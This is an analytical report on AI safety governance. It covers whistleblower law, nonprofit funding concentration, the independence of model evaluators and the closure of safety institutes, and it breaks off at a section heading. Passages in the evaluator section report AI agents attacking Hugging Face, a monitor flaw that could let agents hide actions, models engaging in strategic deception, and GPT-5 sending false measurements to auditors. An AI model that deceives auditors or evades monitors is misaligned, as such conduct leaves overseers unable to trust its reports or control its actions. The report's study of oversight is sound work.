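The danger must involve a "catastrophic risk", which broadly means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law bans frontier developers from retaliating and from using contracts that prevent protected reports. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the state's attorney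 general can enforce the rest of the act. Once an employee shows that the company broke the rules, the company has to prove that it had independent and legitimate reasons for its actions, and a court can order it to pay the employee's legal fees (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead*).

The main weakness of the special protection is that it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

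Suppose a safety tester finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and her company plans to release it anyway. Under SB 53, the company can't lawfully fire her for telling the attorney general. If a colleague who trains the models posts the same finding on social media, SB 53 probably doesn't protect him, both because of his job and because the law covers reports to certain authorities and people inside the company, not to the public. Coxon, who trained models and posted on X, would have had the same two problems if he had spoken out while still employed.

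Retaliation can also be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even SB 53's rules on proof might not help in such a case, since a product can harm children without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

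A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 to protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

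Neither law would have solved the problem at NASA, where warnings reached managers who had stopped finding them alarming. SB 53 does contain one modest rule about listening. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, send whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors every quarter. Directors who have read a report can't later claim that nobody told them, and unlike the employee who wrote it, they may be able to help stop the work.

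## What does dependence on a few donors do to AI safety nonprofits?

AI safety nonprofits depend mostly on donations, and in 2025 about 70% of the money from the field's main philanthropic funders came through one of them, Coefficient Giving. Its staff therefore have great influence over which organisations exist and how large they grow. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed that one donor's failure can leave many grantees short of money at once. There is much weaker evidence that grantees keep quiet to please donors, or that donors neglect advocacy. Much of the field's future money will probably come from shares in AI companies, which may make it harder for nonprofits to criticise those companies.

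### Where the money comes from

The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, itself a small funder, describes many of them as best guesses. The staff column shows the estimated number of people at each funder who work on AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
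| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | 8 |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | 140 |

Coefficient's share of the total was 72% in 2025 and should fall to about 54% in 2026, even though its own giving is growing quickly, because the other funders together expect to give more than five times as much as in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

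These percentages are rough. Coefficient's $409 million includes an $85 million fund that isn't limited to AI, and without it the 2025 share would be 67%. The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, and any of that money BlueDot passes on can be counted again. The table leaves out governments, the AI companies' own safety research and several donors, such as the Future of Life Institute, which gave about $7 million in 2025.

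Some of the funders in the table also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook wealth pays for most of Coefficient's grants, provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both men are also funding the first round of Lightcone Commons. A nonprofit that applies to all three funders therefore relies largely on the same two people's money, even though different judges assess each application.

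Dependence on a few donors matters most to large organisations. A researcher who needs $15,000 can ask BlueDot, which has made more than 1,200 grants and decides on small ones in about five days. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, has a Coefficient grant of $68 million over three years, or nearly $23 million a year. That annual amount is more than a third of SFF's main round, so if Coefficient stopped funding Epoch, very few other funders could replace it. In the terms of resource dependence theory, Coefficient supplies a resource Epoch would struggle to do without.

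### Who decides which organisations exist?

Coefficient Giving openly tries to create organisations. In 2026 it approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million, 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, to help him set up an institute. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new member of Coefficient's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

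Fast decisions can be valuable when technology moves quickly, but they depend heavily on the judgement of two people. Coefficient also says it will keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. If those two people misjudge a proposed organisation, it may never open, so nobody will find out what it would have done.

Leicht's view that a few funders made safety groups alike is plausible, but he has no data to separate their influence from other causes. People who worried about advanced AI early had often read the same books and gone to the same universities, so they might have built similar groups whoever funded them. Comparing groups that Coefficient funded with groups that it rejected but others supported would be more informative. Leicht also suggests that groups with a clear party allegiance or a narrow speciality, such as labour or national security, could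 raise money from donors who would never support a general AI safety group.

### Do grantees hold back?

A nonprofit with one big donor has a reason to avoid upsetting that donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. An adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings in which nonprofits asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. Most organisations consider their funders' views, and asking this is harmful only if a group drops a plan it believes in. Such decisions leave no public record.

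There is better evidence that funders react to what their grantees say and do. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth, days after announcing it, because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs SFF's grant rounds also says it won't support people who spread messages advocating violence, or recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Few would object to the rule on violence, but a campaigner can't easily tell in advance what a funder will consider inflammatory, so the safest response is to avoid saying anything provocative.

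SFF now also asks a panel of nine outside organisations for their views on disputed grants, though the panel cannot approve or veto them. The panel may catch harmful projects, but it gives applicants another reason to stay on good terms with their peers. One of its members, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, depends on the same donors as many of the applicants. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, SFF and Coefficient are both among FAR.AI's main supporters.

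Donors can also change their minds about a whole area of work. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, stopped funding several kinds of work, and Lightcone Infrastructure was among the groups that lost its funding. Two years later Moskovitz agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, had launched. Lightcone survived in the meantime, but a group with fewer supporters might not have.

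None of this shows how often grantees censor themselves. Researchers could ask them in an anonymous survey whether they had dropped or softened any work in the past year because of a funder.

### Does grantmaking favour research over advocacy?

Some advocates say that funders prefer research because most grantmakers are researchers themselves. One of these advocates counted about three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance in the United States in 2025. On the grantmaking teams of five large funders, the same person counted about four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate, and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

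According to this argument, a grantmaker who used to write papers recognises a good paper more easily than a good lobbying plan, and may also know the paper's author. The field already has plenty of policy proposals, so another paper adds less than turning an existing proposal into a bill and finding votes for it.

The counts are one person's classification, and this complaint often comes from people whose own work lost out on funding. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had closed for lack of money that year. A three-to-one ratio also doesn't show what the right ratio would be. Tax law may also explain some of the gap, because American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying and private foundations face a penalty tax if they earmark grants for it. Funders may also have become more cautious after public failures such as the campaign for SB 1047. Research could look safer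 to them because nobody notices when a paper fails by going unused.

Not every funder leans towards research. Tallinn's stated priorities at SFF include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, which would all need political support. Coefficient's priorities are harder to judge because its $351 million for 2025, which covers technical research, security and building up the field, doesn't show how much it spent on persuading politicians or the public.

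Funders are probably somewhat biased towards research, but nobody has measured how much of the gap this bias explains. Someone could start by sorting the more than 4,900 grants in Manifund's database by type of work. They could then ask funders for the applications they rejected and check whether advocacy groups were less likely to be funded than research groups with similar records.

The same critics want funders to score applications against written criteria. In some American programmes for homeless people, an applicant can earn up to 8 points for providing as many homes as it pledged and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. AI governance has no measures as good as these. If funders gave points for meetings with officials, lobbyists would hold more meetings, whether or not they achieved anything. But a funder could still write down its criteria and how much weight each carries,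 then explain any decision that departs from them, which is all the critics ask. A rejected advocacy group could then tell whether the funder objected to its particular plan or to advocacy in general.

### The collapse of FTX's Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 with a small team of grantmakers. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion. Its interests included AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million in 262 grants and investments, and by September more than $160 million.

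In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't pay them because it had secretly lent their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. It is unclear how much of the $160 million had reached grantees before the collapse.

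A grantee that didn't receive an expected payment might have to dismiss people it had just hired. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited affected projects to apply for replacement money. But it also raised its standard for new grants, because many more projects were competing for its funds. The fortune behind it had also shrunk, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, had lost about two-thirds of its market value since January. The field's two largest sources of money had shrunk in the same year.

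Grantees that had received their money could lose it too. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators try to recover gifts it made while insolvent in the previous two years, even if the recipients knew nothing about any fraud, because the company got nothing of equal value in return. FTX's administrators pursued several AI safety groups and related charities:

- Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for projects in the effective altruism movement, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million, everything its British and American arms had received from FTX in 2022.
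- The Center for AI Safety faced a demand for records about $6.5 million it had received.
- Lightcone faced a claim for about $5 million.

The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant voluntarily, because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

The Future Fund tried to spread out its decisions by giving more than 100 people budgets to make grants as they saw fit. This may well have produced a wider range of projects, but it did not protect grantees when FTX failed, because all the money came from FTX. SFF and Lightcone Commons also divide decisions among many judges, but their grantees would still be in trouble if Moskovitz and Tallinn stopped giving.

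There is no sign of wrongdoing at Coefficient, and old Facebook shares are a much safer source of money than a cryptocurrency exchange. But Coefficient's grantees have far more at stake than FTX's did. The Future Fund committed about $160 million in total, less than half of what Coefficient committed in August 2026.

Smaller funders have also let grantees down, though less dramatically. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had given $5 million to $6 million a year, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026.

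### Can money from AI companies pay for their critics?

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $120 billion at the November 2026 offer price. If they gave 1% of that to AI safety each year, they would match Coefficient's giving. But the pledges aren't legally binding, and their value will move with the share price.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, which puts the combined philanthropic assets of donors including Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation at about $370 billion. If they spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually, though much of it would go to causes other than AI. The estimate also assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both list their shares, and OpenAI has postponed its listing.

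Donations from Anthropic's staff could weaken criticism of the company without anyone intending it. Suppose a nonprofit gets half its budget from these donors and concludes that the law should stop Anthropic from training larger models. The donors may think the conclusion is wrong, since many of them believe in Anthropic's strategy, and the next year they give more to a group that helps developers test their models. If thousands of donors make similar choices, groups that improve Anthropic's safeguards will grow while groups that want to stop the company stay small.

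This worry has some support from medicine, where reviews have found that studies funded by drug and device makers favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. The parallel is imperfect, because Anthropic employees who donate give their own money and may disagree with their employer.

Several of the field's older funders already have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first major funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, is one of the smaller funders in the table. Some of these investors may since have sold or given away their shares. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Coefficient and led it for years, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and later joined the company.

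Donors can reduce the conflict. In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures would donate the shares they get when they invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient then doesn't profit when it funds policies that help those companies. That seems a good rule for new investments, though it doesn't settle what should happen to shares that donors bought for themselves years ago. Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It still hopes to direct about $100 million in 2026, so a funder can refuse such money and operate on a fair scale.

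Anthropic's staff could also make their donations less tied to the company by selling their shares first, or by letting independent grantmakers choose the recipients. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the idea that his organisation serves Anthropic's interests. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes him as saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and describing the potential donors as a collection of individuals. But Smith also calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, so it has a reason to keep them happy.

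Berger also replies that there would be less scrutiny of any kind without philanthropy. He says the infrastructure that Redwood Research provides clearly wouldn't exist without donors, and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Redwood, a research nonprofit, received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the incident. The investigation is a strong example of what donors can pay for, but it concerned OpenAI. A better test of independence from donors would be a nonprofit that relies on gifts from Anthropic's staff and publishes something that costs Anthropic a lot of money.

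Another problem, raised by TNW, is that the budget for checking AI companies would certainly shrink if those companies' shares fell. TNW says the need for checking would grow at the same time, but the danger needn't increase, because a crash might leave developers with less money to train larger models. The greater worry is a serious accident that makes share prices crash while the models stay in use. Funders could prepare for that by selling some shares early and keeping enough money in reserve for several years of grants.

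### What the OpenAI Foundation funds

The OpenAI Foundation is expected to provide $250 million for AI safety in 2026, about 0.2% of its $130 billion stake in OpenAI, but even that amount is uncertain. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants or given AI safety groups a way to apply, and it had publicly named only three people on the team.

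The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about its community grants. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. They include arts groups, local news organisations and charities that help people with housing or disability benefits. The nonprofits don't have to use OpenAI's products and can spend the money as they choose, which reduces the risk that the grants are disguised marketing. But the grants support local groups as they explore AI, and do little to fund independent criticism of OpenAI.

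The Foundation needs outsiders who will tell it when the company is wrong so that it can use its veto over safety well. But if it funded that criticism, a damaging report could reduce the value of its own assets. To keep this conflict of interest from affecting grants, it could give an independent body a fixed sum for several years and give up any say over which groups receive the money.

### Would a second Coefficient help?

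According to a 2026 proposal, two funders of Coefficient's size would be better than one twice as big. Under the proposal, donors with new AI wealth would build up one or more rivals instead of giving everything to the largest funder, and Coefficient would not be broken up.

The main benefit of a second funder is that a good project rejected by one can still get money from the other. Suppose a funder wrongly rejects 40% of good projects and wrongly supports 5% of harmful ones (both figures are invented). With two funders that judge independently, only 16% of good projects are rejected by both, but the chance that at least one supports a harmful project rises to almost 10%. That added risk could outweigh the benefit if a harmful project were dangerous enough. In practice, two funders would often make the same mistakes because they would hire from the same small group of people, so both the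 benefit and the added risk would be smaller.

In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna argues for shared expertise. She and Moskovitz found little help for new donors when they started, so they funded a research and grantmaking team that others could use too. Donors can now rely on people who know the subject instead of spending years building their own foundations. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. She admits that for years she didn't fully feel the urgency of AI safety, but she trusted colleagues who did, and Coefficient started funding it in 2015, when few others would. A second funder would have to compete for experienced grantmakers, and the two might pay for the same work by mistake.

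Tuna's interview also contains a good argument for a second large funder. In 2019, Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund, but it was slow to act, partly because it waited for more research. Tuna regrets the delay because lead permanently harms children. Another large funder with the same evidence might have acted sooner.

Coefficient more than doubled its AI safety giving, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. This suggests that a large funder can more than double its giving in a year, which supporters of the proposal doubt. We can't yet tell whether Coefficient chose its grants well at that speed, because many of them are only months old.

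There is a good case for a second large funder, mainly because some nonprofits now need more money than anyone except Coefficient can easily provide. But the donors most able to create one are Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. Their money would make nonprofits less dependent on Moskovitz but more dependent on the success of AI companies, unless the new funder sold its shares in those companies early and its donors gave up control over who receives grants.

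## Can evaluators stay independent of the companies they test?

Evaluators of AI models can refuse a developer's money, but they still need its permission to work. The developer decides which models they see, and it can give its next test to another evaluator if they publish something it dislikes. In a field experiment in India, many pollution audits were false when factories chose and paid their own auditors. Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors removed most of the false reports. The schemes that AI developers and lawmakers introduced in 2026 give evaluators more access, but still seem to let the developer choose its evaluator.

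### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who measures its pollution in three visits and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably weren't taking the measurements.

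Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement over two years with the regulator's help. They studied 473 factories and put about half, chosen at random, under new rules. The others kept hiring their own auditors, paying them about 24,000 rupees on average.

Under the new rules the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

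The engineers also checked some factories under the old rules. There, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many reported readings were just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from honest firms joining the scheme.

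Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What an AI audit scheme could copy

The assigned auditor and the central fund are the easiest parts to copy. A regulator could collect a fee from every frontier developer, choose evaluators from an approved list and pay them a fixed amount. It couldn't choose entirely at random, because there are few evaluators and an expert on biological weapons can't stand in for an expert on deceptive models.

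A second team could also repeat some of the tests on the same saved version of a model. This would work for tests with a clear score, but less well for judgements such as whether training has given a model reasons to deceive people. The accuracy bonus would be even harder to copy, since nobody has a correct result to compare with the evaluator's. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have someone plant a flaw in a test copy of a model, and pay more to evaluators who find it.

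The scheme would also need a regulator willing to act. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An accurate report about an AI model may change nothing if the developer can ignore it without consequences.

### METR, Apollo and the UK's institute

METR gets most of its funding from donations. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. But it uses large amounts of free access to those developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute, another evaluator, is one of METR's funders, so the two aren't fully independent of each other.

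Refusing payment gave METR little freedom at first. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By 2025 it could publish its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5, with some passages removed. METR's Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material it had cut, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the cuts hadn't affected METR's conclusions.

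METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI in July 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

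Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, generally charges developers a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on Apollo's findings and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, had raised money from investors and would sell tools for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Companies that build AI agents are among the customers it most wants, so it may test a developer's models while trying to sell that developer software. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved a board seat for an independent director who may put the mission first. It gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

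Payment hasn't stopped Apollo from criticising its clients. In 2025 Anthropic hired it to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied, and Anthropic published the finding (Quartz, *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*). Anthropic could publish this more easily because it had added safeguards since that version. Apollo also reported that GPT-5 would sometimes send false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, though it deceived less often than an earlier OpenAI model (*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*).

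The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so a developer can't cut its budget. But its access to unreleased models depends on agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary, and a developer could let its agreement lapse. In May 2024 the institute reported that five leading models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It didn't name the models, so the report was awkward for the industry but did little harm to any particular company. A government may also have its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers, such as wanting them to invest in the country.

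The terms on which developers give Apollo and METR access seem to affect their independence at least as much as where their income comes from. Apollo produced harsh findings despite taking developers' money, and METR had to accept OpenAI's limits on what it could publish even though it took none.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's agreement with METR in October 2026 went much further than OpenAI's summer pilot. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

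Other evaluators have weaker rights at Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic during the review.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Six Apollo researchers will work inside the company for four months, looking for signs that its models try to undermine human control. They will see only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to, and talk only to staff whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual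 property, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that OpenAI can also limit the evidence Apollo publishes, which could make the conclusions hard for anyone else to check.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team turned off a monitor for two weeks because it slowed training. Apollo could look for proof in the logs, but it may not get the logs for those weeks if they fall outside the agreed period. If OpenAI then refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can only report that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

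METR had proposed a broader survey, but it can set its own priorities at OpenAI for only one large training run. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

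Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed wrote that these terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they know the work because they were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, current employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

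### Who chooses, pays and dismisses?

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Apparently Anthropic or METR |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI for those that charge; donors for METR | The pilots expire, and OpenAI need not renew them |
| White House accord | Apparently each company | Apparently each company | Apparently each company |
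| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The developer, but it needs an audit every year |

The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes a promise to use an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the government accepts this claim, companies can keep their promise by using evaluators they chose, on terms they negotiated.

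Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

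A fixed fee doesn't remove the incentive that corrupted audits in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. It will get this year's $2 million whatever it writes, but a harsh report could cost it the other $8 million. Gujarat already had technical standards for auditors and limited how long they could serve a factory, but audits were still corrupted.

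The Illinois audit also mainly covers whether a developer follows the law's rules on safety frameworks, so a developer that has promised very little could pass easily. But the audit would at least test whether a developer kept its promises, which none of OpenAI's four pilots covers.

Under the rule on financial interests, Apollo might not qualify to audit a developer that buys its monitoring tools, and METR's free access to models could arguably count as a financial interest too. Illinois will need to settle such questions before 2028, or it may exclude some of the people best able to do the audits.

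### Can a separate body see enough?

An evaluator with no ties to developers might know too little to be useful. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began before the model was finished. Apollo has a commercial interest in getting more access, but its argument is sound, because an outsider who never sees the training can't rule out that a developer trained a model to hide a problem from tests.

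Evaluators need skill as well as access. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found two weaknesses that at first seemed harmless. After more work, its team combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. Less skilled testers might have stopped when the weaknesses seemed harmless.

People with these skills can usually get jobs at frontier developers. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to compete directly with the companies for staff. Some evaluators will therefore have friends at a developer, or may hope to work there one day. Sharing an office with the developer's staff for months could make it even harder for evaluators to stay independent. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Their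 experiment suggests that better incentives can still make auditors much more impartial, although Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a regulator sends those examiners, and the bank can't ask for different ones. AI evaluators could have the same close access and outside control if a regulator or an independent fund chose and paid them, and only that body could dismiss them. They would need to stay for several years, because a new team could take months to understand a developer's systems.

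Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough money and access, but each developer would still engage its own evaluator. Until that changes, an evaluator's best protection may be its reputation. Anthropic would have to explain why if it stopped using METR, but hardly anyone would notice if a developer dropped a little-known evaluator.

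## Why have AI safety nonprofits closed or changed course?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in 2024 after its relations with Oxford University broke down, although it still had money. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) ran out of money a year later because donors stopped supporting it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is still open, but it gave up its main research programme and now tries to persuade the public and governments to halt work on superhuman AI. Whether an organisation stays open does not show how much impact it has had.

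| | FHI | MIRI | CAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2005–2024 | Since 2000 | 2023–2025 |
| Largest staff | About 40 | A few dozen | 10 |
| Legal position | Part of Oxford's philosophy faculty | Independent charity | Independent lobbying nonprofit |
| Turning point | Oxford's freeze on hiring and fundraising, 2020 | Leaders lost hope in the main research, 2020 | Most funders refused support, 2025 |

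### What FHI did with its freedom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI to study the biggest questions about humanity's future, including what might cause human extinction. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, paid for the first three years as part of a much larger gift to Oxford. Bostrom could afford only three researchers at first. One of them, Anders Sandberg, recalls in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that they sometimes had to study less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Later a reinsurance company gave £0.9 million for research into whether insurers were in danger because they all used the same risk models.

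FHI's funding grew after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people, became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what FHI's main supporters had given between 2005 and 2016, and FHI could largely decide how to spend it.

Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from ordinary academic life. They didn't have to teach, had few planning meetings and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals. Contracts typically lasted two or three years, and FHI offered to extend perhaps 30% of them. The short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual people at a university where dismissing anyone was almost impossible. They probably also put off good researchers who needed a steadier job.

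*Superintelligence* grew out of one chapter of a planned book on existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A grant with fixed deliverables might not have allowed that change of plan. FHI's largest team, on AI governance, became the independent research centre GovAI. Jan Leike did research at FHI before leading safety work at OpenAI. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also credits FHI staff with some of the first practical experiments on alignment, and with a test of truthfulness that major developers still use.

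It is hard to say how much of this came from FHI's freedom. The institute also had exceptional people, and Oxford's name helped attract more. Sandberg quotes a member who thinks that the institute depended on those people and their intellectual culture, and that a manager who copied its structure would achieve little.

### How relations with Oxford failed

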